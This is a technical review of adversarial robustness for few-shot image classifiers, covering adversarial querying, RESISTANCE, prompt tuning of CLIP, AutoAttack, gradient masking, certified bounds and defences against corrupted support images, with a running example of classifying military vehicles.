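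Nayak and colleagues, who train without attacks, also train without episodes. Their network learns to produce similar features for a base image and a blurred version that keeps only its low-frequency content. They report that this raises one-shot robust accuracy on CIFAR-FS by 60.55 points under PGD and 62.05 points under AutoAttack, with a minor drop in clean accuracy. Such robustness would exceed that of every adversarially trained model described here. Their method also adapts to the query images, so a fair attack has to account for that adaptation.

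### RESISTANCE: combining both kinds of training

*Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) argues that training on episodes and ordinary training are complementary. Its method, RESISTANCE, trains two copies of the same extractor. One, the *similarity learner*, trains on episodes with class averages, much like ProtoNet with AQ. The other, the *class learner*, trains to tell all the base classes apart. Both use a TRADES-style loss.

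A third set of weights, $\theta_u$, follows the average of the two learners' weights, $\theta_s$ and $\theta_c$:

$$\theta_u \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_u + 0.01\left(\frac{\theta_s + \theta_c}{2}\right)$$

From epoch 40 of 50, the program copies $\theta_u$ back into both learners every ten steps, which stops them from diverging. After training, the program keeps only $\theta_u$ and fits a logistic regression head to each new task's clean support images.

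Two further components coordinate the learners' training. Attacks on both learners start from a shared perturbation for each class instead of random noise. The program also lowers the learning rate of whichever learner is currently more robust. If one learner's predictions change three times as much under attack as the other's, the more robust learner trains at half its normal rate.

On five-shot CIFAR-FS with a 12-layer network, the class learner alone scored 60.22% on clean images and 45.84% under AutoAttack. Merging it with a similarity learner raised these scores to 68.12% and 53.07%. Adding the shared starting perturbations and the adjusted learning rates raised them further to 74.83% and 58.76%. On Mini-ImageNet, the full method scored 68.79% and 50.52%.

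Training on Mini-ImageNet took 16.9 hours, compared with 10.7 for GR. Replacing the multi-step training attack with a single-step one cut the 16.9 hours to 5.3, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 50.52% to 50.35%.

Dong and colleagues also compared the two kinds of learner on the same networks, which is closer to a controlled test of episodic training than the earlier comparisons were.

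| Training, five-shot CIFAR-FS | Clean | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, episodes | 68.57% | 45.65% |
| ResNet18, all classes at once | 66.15% | 48.81% |
| ResNet34, episodes | 72.44% | 49.85% |
| ResNet34, all classes at once | 69.92% | 53.61% |
| Two merged ResNet12s, both with episodes | 69.63% | 46.33% |
| Two merged ResNet12s, both with all classes at once | 67.37% | 51.17% |
| Two merged ResNet12s, one of each | 74.83% | 58.76% |

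When trained without episodes, ResNet18 and ResNet34 are 3 to 4 points more robust and about 2.5 points less accurate on clean images, so episodes aren't necessary for robustness at five shots. Episodic training does seem to add something useful, because merging an episodic learner with a class learner gives robust accuracy 7.6 points higher than merging two class learners. This comparison covers one data set and comes from the team that proposed the combination.

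How the learners are combined also matters. When Dong and colleagues trained them separately and joined their feature vectors end to end, clean accuracy was 72.06% but robust accuracy was only 32.83%. Averaging the two learners' predictions gave 67.80% clean accuracy and 51.73% robust accuracy. As with distribution calibration, high clean accuracy was a poor indicator of robustness.

Recent work on scarce data hasn't directly tested episodic training. The supplementary materials for *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (2026) compare the staged training described earlier with ordinary adversarial training and several newer defences, but not with AQ, GR or RESISTANCE.

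### When new classes differ from the base classes

In CIFAR-FS, a novel class may have close relatives among the base classes. FC100 uses the same CIFAR-100 photographs but keeps groups of related classes together, so its novel classes come from groups absent from training. It has 60 base classes, almost as many as CIFAR-FS, but robustness is far lower. RESISTANCE's five-shot accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 58.76% on CIFAR-FS to 34.66% on FC100, GR's from 50.91% to 30.98%, and AQ's from 41.56% to 22.13%, which is barely above guessing.

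Dong and colleagues also trained models on one photograph set and tested them on another with different classes and image sizes. These are the five-shot results under 20-step PGD:

| Method | Mini-ImageNet to CIFAR-FS, clean | Mini-ImageNet to CIFAR-FS, robust | CIFAR-FS to Mini-ImageNet, clean | CIFAR-FS to Mini-ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 61.05% | 37.33% | 56.90% | 19.10% |
| GR | 60.86% | 45.17% | 50.73% | 33.19% |
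| RESISTANCE | 64.13% | 53.42% | 56.04% | 39.19% |

GR's original paper reported 52.72% and 40.40% on the same two transfers and attributed five to six points of each to the auxiliary classifier. The 2024 figures are more than seven points lower, so the classifier's contribution is uncertain.

AQ keeps much of its robustness when transferred from Mini-ImageNet to CIFAR-FS. In the other direction, its robust accuracy falls below chance while its clean accuracy stays above 50%, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the problem. RESISTANCE was even slightly more robust on FC100 after training on Mini-ImageNet than after training on FC100's own base classes, with 35.45% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 34.66%. A varied set of base classes can evidently make up for some difference between the images. However, all these transfers are between ordinary photographs, and moving from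 photographs to radar changes far more than the image size.

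## Robust accuracy at one, five, ten and sixteen examples per class

With one example per class, adversarial querying (AQ, which attacks only the query images during training) gives almost no robustness on Mini-ImageNet. On CIFAR-FS, it gives about half of what it gives with five examples, counting from the 20% that random guessing scores. These are the robust accuracies that Goldblum and colleagues measured in five-way tasks under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

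| Learner trained with AQ | CIFAR-FS, one-shot | CIFAR-FS, five-shot | Mini-ImageNet, one-shot | Mini-ImageNet, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-D2 | 32.33% | 44.80% | 20.59% | 31.52% |
| MetaOptNet | 30.74% | 43.79% | 18.37% | 28.08% |
| ProtoNet | 26.48% | 40.11% | 17.69% | 27.99% |
| MAML | – | – | 17.9% | 23.07% |

### From one example to five

On one-shot Mini-ImageNet, only R2-D2 beats random guessing (20%) under attack. ProtoNet classifies 33.31% of clean images correctly but only 17.69% of attacked ones. R2-D2's margin of 0.59 points over guessing is too small to rely on. In the five-shot test, attacking from 20 random starting points lowered R2-D2's accuracy by 1.2 points, and a similar drop would put its one-shot accuracy below 20%.

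A single example per class is risky because the head cannot average it with others. In the two-feature example, if the support set held only the atypical truck at (4, 2) and one launcher at (6, 2), the launcher query at (4.5, 3) would be closer to the truck than to the launcher example. ProtoNet's formula would give "launcher" a probability of 12%, even without an attack. With a typical truck at (2, 4) instead, the probability would be 98%.

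For ProtoNet on Mini-ImageNet, the choice of training method matters less at one shot than at five. At one shot, ProtoNet scored 18.06% under attack with the extractor from ordinary adversarial training and 17.69% with adversarial querying (AQ). At five shots, AQ led by 5.7 points. For R2-D2 on CIFAR-FS, however, AQ was already 5.6 points ahead at one shot.

Robust accuracy with one example per class depends on the images. On Omniglot's handwritten characters, MAML trained with AQ scored 88.72% under attack with one example and 95.85% with five.

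One row of the TRADES results shows almost no benefit from extra examples. With the highest weight on stability, R2-D2 scored 34.27% clean and 22.00% robust on one-shot Mini-ImageNet, and 34.29% and 22.04% on five-shot. On CIFAR-FS, with the same setting, the four extra examples raised clean accuracy by 14 points and robust accuracy by 12. The apparently poor five-shot result for TRADES may therefore be a one-shot result entered in the wrong table.

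### Retained robustness

Undefended accuracy also rises with the number of examples, so part of the gain from one shot to five simply reflects an easier task. *Retained robustness* allows for this by dividing the defended model's margin over guessing, measured under attack, by the undefended model's margin on clean images:

$$\text{retained robustness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{undefended clean accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

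For R2-D2 on five-shot Mini-ImageNet, this is (31.52 − 20) / (73.02 − 20), or 22%. A value of 100% would mean that the defended model is as accurate under attack as the undefended model is on clean images.

| R2-D2 | Undefended, clean | AQ, clean | AQ, robust | Retained robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, one-shot | 55.22% | 37.91% | 20.59% | 2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, five-shot | 73.02% | 57.87% | 31.52% | 22% |
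| CIFAR-FS, one-shot | 68.36% | 52.38% | 32.33% | 25% |
| CIFAR-FS, five-shot | 82.81% | 69.25% | 44.80% | 39% |

Going from one to five examples per class improves robustness on both data sets by more than the easier task alone would explain. But R2-D2 retains slightly more of its accuracy under attack with one example per class on CIFAR-FS than with five on Mini-ImageNet. The choice of photographs therefore matters about as much as the number of examples, so that number alone can't predict robustness on a new collection of vehicle images.

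Retained robustness combines two losses, because AQ lowers accuracy on clean images and the attack then lowers it further. On one-shot Mini-ImageNet, AQ keeps 51% of the undefended model's margin over guessing on clean images, and the attack leaves 3% of that remaining margin. At five shots, AQ keeps 71% and the attack leaves 30% of that. Most of the improvement on Mini-ImageNet therefore comes from better resistance to the attack. On CIFAR-FS, the share kept on clean images rises from 67% at one shot to 78% at five, and the share of that left after the attack rises from 38% to 50%.

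The ratio also favours learners that were weak to begin with. On five-shot Mini-ImageNet, MetaOptNet with AQ reaches 28.08% accuracy under attack and ProtoNet with AQ reaches 27.99%. Yet MetaOptNet retains 14% and ProtoNet 16%, because undefended MetaOptNet is eight points more accurate. Comparing robust accuracies directly is therefore a better way to choose a learner.

Neither number measures how errors are distributed across classes. In a five-way task, a model could score 45% under attack by recognising each of four common vehicles 56% of the time and never recognising the rare launcher.

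### Estimating accuracy at ten examples

Goldblum and colleagues tested only one and five shots. Two measurements don't determine the shape of a curve, so these estimates for ten shots are rough. If the gap to a final accuracy shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples per class, R2-D2 with AQ would reach about 33% on Mini-ImageNet and 46% on CIFAR-FS at ten shots. If the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the estimates are 34% and 48%. If accuracy instead rises by a fixed amount each time $n$ doubles, they are 36% and 50%.

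All three estimates assume a smooth curve. The methods described next have results at more shot counts, so we can check that assumption.

### Adversarial prompt tuning

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. The best known is CLIP, which learned from about 400 million such pairs. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the image's vector $z(x)$ with one text vector $t_c$ for each class, made from a phrase such as "a photo of a truck":

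$$p(y = c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z(x), t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z(x), t_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the best match. CLIP can therefore assign an image to a class without labelled examples of that class.

Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors $v$ that training can adjust. The text encoder receives these vectors followed by the class name. In adversarial prompt tuning, the attacker changes the pixels of the labelled images while the trainer adjusts the vectors:

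$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(z(x+\delta),\, t(v),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Both encoders stay frozen, so training fits only a small number of values. Unlike AQ, prompt tuning attacks the few images of the new class.

Changing only the text vectors does little for robustness if small pixel changes can still move the image vector a long way. Zhou, Lin and colleagues tested this with ordinary CLIP in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024). Averaged over 11 data sets, robust accuracy was 3.75% with one image per class and 6.42% with sixteen, even at a perturbation budget of 1/255. This agrees with the earlier finding that a robust head can't make up for an extractor that is not robust.

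### FAP from one to sixteen examples

Zhou and colleagues' method, FAP, also inserts trainable vectors among the image patches in the first nine layers of the image encoder. A learned linear map computes the text vectors from the image vectors. In total, FAP trains about 420,000 parameters.

Its loss resembles TRADES, but FAP multiplies the stability penalty by a term that grows when the clean and attacked images have similar vectors:

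$$L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\big[\cos(z(x), z(x+\delta)) + 1\big]\; D\big(p(x),\, p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Zhou and colleagues use a training term that rewards different image vectors for a clean image and its attacked version, whereas R-MAML's contrastive term rewards similar ones. They argue that without their term, training can lower the penalty by generating weaker attacks, which teaches the model little. In their test, the term raised robust accuracy from 37.70% to 39.15% on the classes used for tuning, and from 21.18% to 23.65% on other classes.

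The 11 data sets include photographs of 196 car models and 100 aircraft variants, as well as satellite images of ten types of land use. Every test uses all the classes in its data set. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested at 1/255, used 100 PGD steps in the test, and averaged three runs.

| Images per class | Average, clean | Average, robust | Cars, robust | Aircraft, robust | Satellite, robust |
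|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.42% | 7.88% | 4.83% | 0.07% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 48.17% | 14.05% | 7.27% | 1.10% | 1.00% |
| 4 | 53.38% | 19.59% | 11.17% | 3.93% | 3.60% |
| 8 | 62.17% | 29.51% | 15.10% | 6.07% | 29.30% |
| 16 | 65.32% | 34.61% | 19.23% | 7.97% | 39.73% |

Untuned CLIP averages 61.91% on clean images and 4.26% under attack. Tuning with FAP on one image per class lowers clean accuracy by 26 points and raises robust accuracy by fewer than four. FAP needs eight images per class to match untuned CLIP on clean images, and at that point its robust accuracy is seven times as high.

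Cars and aircraft are closer to military vehicles than pets or flowers are, so the results on them are discouraging. With sixteen images of each aircraft variant, FAP classifies 23.50% of clean photographs correctly and 7.97% of attacked ones. Telling 100 similar aircraft apart is much harder than choosing among five classes, but the attacker may change each pixel value by only one brightness level.

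The average rises by almost ten points between four and eight images per class, more than in any other step. Three data sets (satellite images, pets and textures) account for 63% of that rise, which may reflect training runs that failed with four images. On pets, robust accuracy fell from 12.67% with two images per class to 9.30% with four, then jumped to 34.57% with eight. With four images, the standard deviation across the three runs was 12.30 points, larger than the mean, so some runs evidently learned almost nothing.

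Zhou and colleagues found similar failures with an earlier loss that uses only attacked images. On some draws of eight texture images per class, the loss stopped falling soon after training began. Tuning on the clean images before the attacked ones fixed the problem, which is why FAP's loss includes a clean term. Extra examples therefore help partly by making a failed run less likely. An average over three runs doesn't show that risk, which matters to someone who has one set of five images and can't draw another.

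FAP's results also show how unreliable the ten-shot estimates are. The three formulas, fitted to FAP's average robust accuracy at one and four images per class, predict 22%, 23% and 25% at eight images, but the measured value was 29.51%.

### ADAPT and the score H

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, studied a different failure of adversarial prompt tuning, in which robustness held steady on the training classes but fell on other classes as training went on. They attribute this to shortcuts, which are features that resist attacks on the training classes but are meaningless for other classes.

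Their method, ADAPT, trains extra *decoy* prompts to pick up these shortcuts. A decoy learns to classify attacked images correctly while its text vectors move away from those of the ordinary handwritten phrase. The *target* prompt, the one used after training, minimises

$$L_{\text{attacked}} + \beta\,\|t - t_H\|_1 + \lambda \cos^2(\bar t,\, \bar t_d)$$

where $t$ are the target's text vectors, $t_H$ those of the handwritten phrase, and $\bar t$ and $\bar t_d$ the target's and decoy's vectors averaged over classes. The second term keeps the target close to the ordinary meaning of the class names. The third pushes it towards a right angle with the decoy, so that it relies less on whatever the decoy has learned.

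Chen and colleagues summarise few-shot results with a score $H$, the harmonic mean of clean accuracy $A$ and robust accuracy $R$:

$$H = \frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

The harmonic mean $H$ of clean and robust accuracy stays closer to the smaller of the two, so a model can't make up for poor robustness with high clean accuracy. But $H$ is higher than robust accuracy whenever the attack lowers accuracy. The version of ADAPT that tunes both image and text vectors has an average $H$ of 19.96% with one image per class, while its robust accuracy is 13.53%.

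The following results use the same 11 data sets as FAP and again 100 PGD steps, but a budget of 4/255. The average robust accuracies for four and sixteen images were calculated from $H$ and the clean accuracy. The row for zero images shows the model before tuning.

| Images per class | Average H | Average, clean | Average, robust | Cars, clean | Cars, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.34% | 33.67% | 10.79% | 10.32% | 0.99% |
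| 1 | 19.96% | 38.06% | 13.53% | 26.90% | 3.52% |
| 4 | 24.78% | 45.09% | about 17.1% | 34.05% | 5.32% |
| 16 | 30.11% | 51.08% | about 21.3% | 38.68% | 7.18% |

The text-only version scores slightly lower, with an $H$ of 19.04%, 23.37% and 29.53% at one, four and sixteen images.

Chen and colleagues start from a CLIP model that earlier researchers had made more robust with TeCoA, a method that adversarially trains the encoder's weights. Before few-shot training, this model has half the robust accuracy it reaches with sixteen labelled images per class. The first image per class adds 2.7 points of robust accuracy, and the next fifteen add about eight more.

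The starting model can matter more than the attack budget. When Chen and colleagues ran FAP from the TeCoA model with one image per class, its $H$ of 19.55% and clean accuracy of 37.78% imply a robust accuracy of about 13.2% at 4/255. In the original experiments, FAP started from ordinary CLIP and scored only 7.88% at 1/255. A larger budget can only help the attacker, so the higher score must come from the model. For a vehicle with only one or two images, robust training beforehand may help more than a better tuning method.

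Learning some classes can also weaken robustness on others. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues tuned a model on half the classes, using sixteen images per class, then tested it on the other half, for which it had only the class names. Robust accuracy on those other classes was 16.14% before tuning and fell to 10.96% after ordinary adversarial prompt tuning. It was 15.65% after text-only ADAPT and 17.76% after the image-and-text version. This matters for a system that has to recognise some vehicle classes from a few images and others from none.

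### Why these results do not form one curve

Combining AQ's one- and five-shot results with a sixteen-shot result from prompt tuning does not give a reliable estimate at ten shots, because the estimate depends on which sixteen-shot result is used. On Mini-ImageNet, a straight line from AQ's five-shot 31.52% to FAP's 34.61% gives 33% at ten shots. A line to ADAPT's 21.3% gives 27%, as if extra examples made the classifier worse. ADAPT's $H$ of 30.11% is not a robust accuracy, and using it as the endpoint makes robustness look flat after five shots.

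The experiments differ in almost everything besides the number of examples:

| | AQ with R2-D2 | FAP | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes in each test | 5 | 10 to 1,000 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Accuracy of guessing | 20% | about 2% on average | about 2% on average |
| Budget | 8/255 | 1/255 | 4/255 |
| PGD steps in the test | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Earlier training | 64 base classes | CLIP's image-text pairs | CLIP's pairs, then adversarial training |
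| Labelled images during adaptation | clean | clean and attacked | attacked |

FAP's smaller budget makes its task easier, but choosing among 196 car models makes it harder. Subtracting chance accuracy corrects for guessing but not for the difficulty of telling similar classes apart, and average accuracies alone are not enough to convert a 196-way result into a five-way one.

In AQ's tests, almost all of the classifier's information about a new class comes from the support images, whereas CLIP was probably trained on many captioned photographs of common cars. CLIP classifies 60.4% of the clean car photographs correctly without any labelled examples, so sixteen images add to what it learned in training. A rarely imaged launcher may have few captioned photographs online, and what CLIP learned from photographs may be of little use for classifying a radar image of one.

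Interpolating between measurements is more reasonable within a single method. FAP's average robust accuracy at ten images per class should lie between its 29.51% at eight and 34.61% at sixteen, probably near 31%. This estimate applies only to those data sets at 1/255.

Testing AQ directly at ten shots would take little effort, since it only requires fitting R2-D2's head to 50 support images instead of 25 and attacking the queries as before. Mini-ImageNet has more than enough images of each test class for ten or twenty shots. MSTAR would allow the same test on radar images, provided that the extractor wasn't trained on the chosen vehicles.

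## Guarantees, stronger attacks and corrupted labelled examples

Accuracy under 20-step PGD is only an upper bound on robustness, since a better search might find harmful changes that PGD missed. In the tests described so far, the attacker is also assumed to leave the support images alone, but corrupting one of them changes the classifier itself.

### How PGD can miss harmful changes

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it cannot make progress if the gradient is zero. In the two-feature example, the head gives the launcher query a 98% probability of being a launcher because its squared distances to the two centres differ by 4. Multiplying every squared distance by 50 does not change the head's decisions, but it raises the difference to 200 and lowers the probability of "truck" to about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD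 stays at its random starting point. Measured robust accuracy would be close to clean accuracy, even though moving the features to (3.5, 3) would still cause a misclassification. Researchers call this *gradient masking*.

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist against such mistakes in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises its advice as using several kinds of attack, checking that each has converged, and adapting the attack to the defence. For example, if a defence filters the image first, the attacker should compute the gradient through the filter.

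### Other attacks on adversarial querying

Goldblum and colleagues tried three further attacks on R2-D2. MI-FGSM is an iterated attack that carries over part of each step's direction to the next. DeepFool treats the boundary between classes as flat and moves the image towards the nearest point on it. In a *transfer attack*, the opponent computes the changes on a different network and applies them to the target. The different network here was an adversarially trained 12-layer one.

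| Attack on R2-D2, five-shot | Mini-ImageNet, AQ | Mini-ImageNet, robust transfer | CIFAR-FS, AQ | CIFAR-FS, robust transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 31.52% | 25.33% | 44.80% | 33.33% |
| PGD, 20 starts | 30.31% | 19.75% | 46.57% | 33.17% |
| MI-FGSM | 31.87% | 24.01% | 53.46% | 38.28% |
| DeepFool, two iterations | 14.45% | 0.42% | 14.45% | 1.41% |
| Transfer attack | – | – | 59.68% | 42.02% |

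The transfer attack gives the most useful evidence. If AQ's robustness came from gradient masking, changes computed on another network could do more damage than PGD on the model itself. They did much less, with accuracy at 59.68% under the transfer attack and 44.80% under PGD. The same changes reduced the accuracy of an undefended R2-D2 to 0.00%, so they were not simply too weak.

DeepFool's results mean little here because the attack has no perturbation budget and can change pixels by more than 8/255. AQ scores 14.45% on both data sets, which may be a copying error.

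Goldblum and colleagues reported accuracy against each attack separately. An opponent could try all of the attacks on every image and keep whichever works, so accuracy against such an opponent would be no higher than the lowest single-attack score.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), works in this way. It runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

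- APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, adjusting its own step size
- APGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss based on the differences between class scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients.

The second attack's loss divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying all scores by 50 does not change the loss. Square Attack can succeed even where the gradient is zero.

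Croce and Hein retested 49 published defences of ordinary classifiers with AutoAttack. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. In the exception, the original evaluation had already used PGD with 200 steps from 180 starting points, and the two results differed by 0.03 points.

Even a thorough PGD test can overestimate robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained on all of CIFAR10 scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD at 8/255 but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

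The known drops are smaller for few-shot learners. The PGD results below come from *Improving Adversarially Robust Few Shot Image Classification With Generalizable Representations*, which introduced GR, and the AutoAttack results come from later tests by Dong and colleagues.

| Five-shot, 8/255 | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQ, CIFAR-FS | 44.01% | 41.56% | 2.5 |
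| GR, CIFAR-FS | 52.66% | 50.91% | 1.8 |
| GR, Mini-ImageNet | 50.71% | 47.59% | 3.1 |

The drops are approximate because the two papers may have used separately trained models, but they suggest that most of the robustness measured with PGD is real. Losing a few points matters more when accuracy is close to guessing. If R2-D2 with AQ also lost three points on Mini-ImageNet, its robust accuracy would be about 28.5%, and its margin over guessing would shrink by a quarter.

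### A defence that blurs the image

Nayak and colleagues train without attacked images and report much higher robustness than AQ's. On five-shot CIFAR-FS, their method scores 79.79% on clean images, 75.93% under 20-step PGD and 77.08% under AutoAttack, with both attacks at 8/255. On five-shot Mini-ImageNet, PGD lowers its accuracy from 66.33% to 65.80%.

The method relies on coarse image content. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail, and a filter blurs the image by keeping only the patterns below a chosen frequency, the *radius*. A teacher network trains on the original photographs. A student network then learns to give outputs similar to the teacher's for blurred versions, starting with mild blur at radius 16 and moving towards heavy blur at radius 2. At test time, the student classifies several blurred versions of the query,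 and a weighted average of its scores determines the class.

Blurring removes many adversarial changes, but not all. On a 32 by 32 image, a filter of radius 2 keeps 9 of the 1,024 frequency components in each colour channel. If an opponent randomly raises or lowers every value by 8 brightness levels, the filter shrinks the change to a typical size of about 0.75 levels, but a slow wave of 8 levels across the image passes through at full strength. An opponent who knows about the filter would use such waves, and PGD can find them if it computes the gradient through the filter.

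Nayak and colleagues do not describe such an attack. They describe attacks that fool the student network and observe that these mainly alter fine detail, which the filter removes. AutoAttack includes a stronger form of PGD and keeps the worst outcome of four attacks, yet in their results it left higher accuracy than plain PGD. With a small four-layer network on one-shot CIFAR-FS, accuracy was 42.75% under AutoAttack and 34.13% under PGD, so at least one attack missed many harmful changes.

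The test procedure may also help the defender, because the network fine-tunes on the unlabelled query images before the attack alters them. In practice, a classifier would receive only the altered versions. Without fine-tuning on the queries, accuracy under PGD falls from 75.93% to 61.82% at five shots and from 60.55% to 41.55% at one shot.

This version without query fine-tuning also scores 66.94% under PGD with ten images per class and 69.17% with fifteen. These figures come from the same kind of test, so we can't use them to predict robustness at ten shots. Computing the attack through the filter and the averaged scores would show how much of the measured robustness is real.

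### ANROT-HELANet and one-step tests

Lee and colleagues claim that ANROT-HELANet, which compares classes by Hellinger distance, resists adversarial changes up to $\epsilon = 0.30$. Their reported accuracies are for FGSM, an attack that is not adapted to the Hellinger distance or the network's attention mechanism.

The results are suspiciously good for budgets this large. If $\epsilon$ is a fraction of the brightness range, an opponent with a budget of 0.25 can turn every value between 0.25 and 0.75 into the same mid-grey and bring all other values within 0.25 of it. Many photographs would lose most of their content, yet the reported accuracy at this budget is 68.6%. The most likely explanation is that an attack with one gradient step does only a small part of the damage an opponent could do.

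Training on one-step attacks does not guarantee robustness to stronger ones either. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, an FGSM-trained network scored 84.89% on clean CIFAR10 images and 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Lee and colleagues also generate their adversarial samples before training the network, whereas ordinary adversarial training computes new attacks as the weights change. ANROT-HELANet may still be more robust than an undefended learner, but showing this would require testing it with a multi-step attack.

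### Certified accuracy

A certificate is a proof that no harmful change exists, and it replaces the search for one. *Certified accuracy*, or verified accuracy, is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best available attack.

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) produces such proofs by tracking the range of values each part of a network can take. At 8/255, every pixel value lies in an interval that extends 8/255 on either side of the original. If the inputs to a linear layer $Wx + b$ have interval centres $c$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs have

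$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the same kind of rule layer by layer gives an interval for every feature.

For the launcher query in the two-feature example, the squared distance to the truck centre minus that to the launcher centre is

$$8f_1 - 4f_2 - 20$$

which equals 4 at the query's features, (4.5, 3). If IBP proves that neither feature can move by more than 0.3, the difference can fall by at most $12 \times 0.3 = 3.6$. It stays positive, so no permitted change can make the head answer "truck". If the proven limit is 0.4, the difference could fall by 4.8 and the proof fails.

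IBP can fail to prove robustness even when no attack exists, because it ignores links between values. Suppose two features both equal a pixel value that lies between −1 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but IBP gives it a range of −2 to 2. Such errors grow through many layers, so a network usually has to be trained with IBP to keep its intervals narrow.

*A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* does this on the base classes, with ResNet18 and a budget of 8/255. It fits the head to the clean support images as before, as either a linear classifier or the calibrated centroid.

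| One-shot CIFAR-FS | Clean | 20-step PGD | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, calibrated centroid | 48.89% | 27.16% | – |
| IBP training, linear head | 37.01% | 26.77% | 21.79% |
| IBP training, calibrated centroid | 37.72% | 28.12% | 23.25% |

The true robust accuracy of the IBP model with the centroid head therefore lies between about 23% and 28%. The lower bound is verified, so no attack within the budget can push accuracy on these test images below it, but it is only 3.25 points above chance.

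Training with IBP gives clean accuracy 11 points lower than PGD training, and accuracy under PGD attack about one point higher. It also took 1,000 epochs instead of 250. The guarantee is real but too weak to be of much use to someone with a single image of a vehicle.

### Limiting how far features can move

Another kind of proof relies on a limit to how quickly the features change as the image changes. An extractor is *L-Lipschitz* if moving the image by some distance moves its features by at most $L$ times that distance. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* proves that if this holds around an image, and the head's prediction stays the same within a distance $\rho$ of the image's features, then the whole classifier's prediction stays the same within $\rho/L$ of the image.

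The launcher query lies 0.447 from the boundary between the two centres. With $L = 2$, the certificate would cover image changes of Euclidean length up to 0.22. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-FS image by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74. To cover a change that large, $L$ would have to be about 0.26 or less. It is difficult to keep $L$ that small without also drawing the classes together. In the extreme case, an extractor that gives every image the same features has $L = 0$ but cannot distinguish the classes.

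The paper adds Gaussian noise to training images and penalises the network when the features move too far, but it does not prove a value of $L$ for its networks. Random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose, so a network that passes this check may still be vulnerable to a small adversarial change. The paper therefore calls its robustness "empirical rather than certified".

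On MNIST digits, a model with Lipschitz training and a prototype head kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while all the models without the Lipschitz constraint essentially collapsed. The other tests used CIFAR10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet classes. All three datasets have many images per class, so the benefit for a class learned from five images is unknown.

### One corrupted image among five

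All the defences so far assume clean support images, but the few images of a rare vehicle may come from sources that the builder doesn't control. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* describes ASP, an attack that uses PGD to alter support images so that the adapted classifier misclassifies more queries. Even a small share of altered support images can greatly reduce accuracy.

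For a class centre that averages $K$ images, replacing an image with features $z$ by one with features $z'$ moves the centre by

$$\Delta c = \frac{z' - z}{K}$$

Suppose an opponent replaces one of the launcher images at (6, 2) with an image whose features are (16, 2). With five launcher images, the centre moves from (6, 2) to (8, 2). The unaltered launcher query at (4.5, 3) is then at a squared distance of 13.25 from the launcher centre and 7.25 from the truck centre, so the head classifies it as a truck. With 500 images, the centre moves only to (6.02, 2), and the head still classifies the query as a launcher. To move the centre to (8, 2), the opponent would have to make the same change to 100 of the 500 images or find one image with features near (1006, 2).

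Scaling all feature vectors to length one limits the damage, because two such vectors can be at most 2 apart. One corrupted image can then move a five-image average by at most 0.4 and a 500-image average by at most 0.004. A movement of 0.4 can still change many answers.

A robust extractor also helps if the opponent can change each pixel only slightly, because it turns small pixel changes into small feature changes. It gives no such protection if the opponent swaps the whole image or its label. With only five images, a person could inspect each one for an obvious swap, but would probably miss a change of a few brightness levels.

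### Trimmed means and medians

A *trimmed mean* drops the most extreme values before averaging. After the corruption, the first features of the five launcher images are 5, 6, 6, 7 and 16. Dropping the smallest and largest leaves an average of 6.33. The second feature still averages 2, so the centre is at (6.33, 2) and the query is classified as "launcher". The result would be the same if the largest value were a million instead of 16.

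The *median* keeps only the middle value, which is 6 here, so the centre does not move at all. With five images, dropping one value at each end protects against one corrupted image, while the median protects against two. Neither protects against three, because most of the images are then corrupted.

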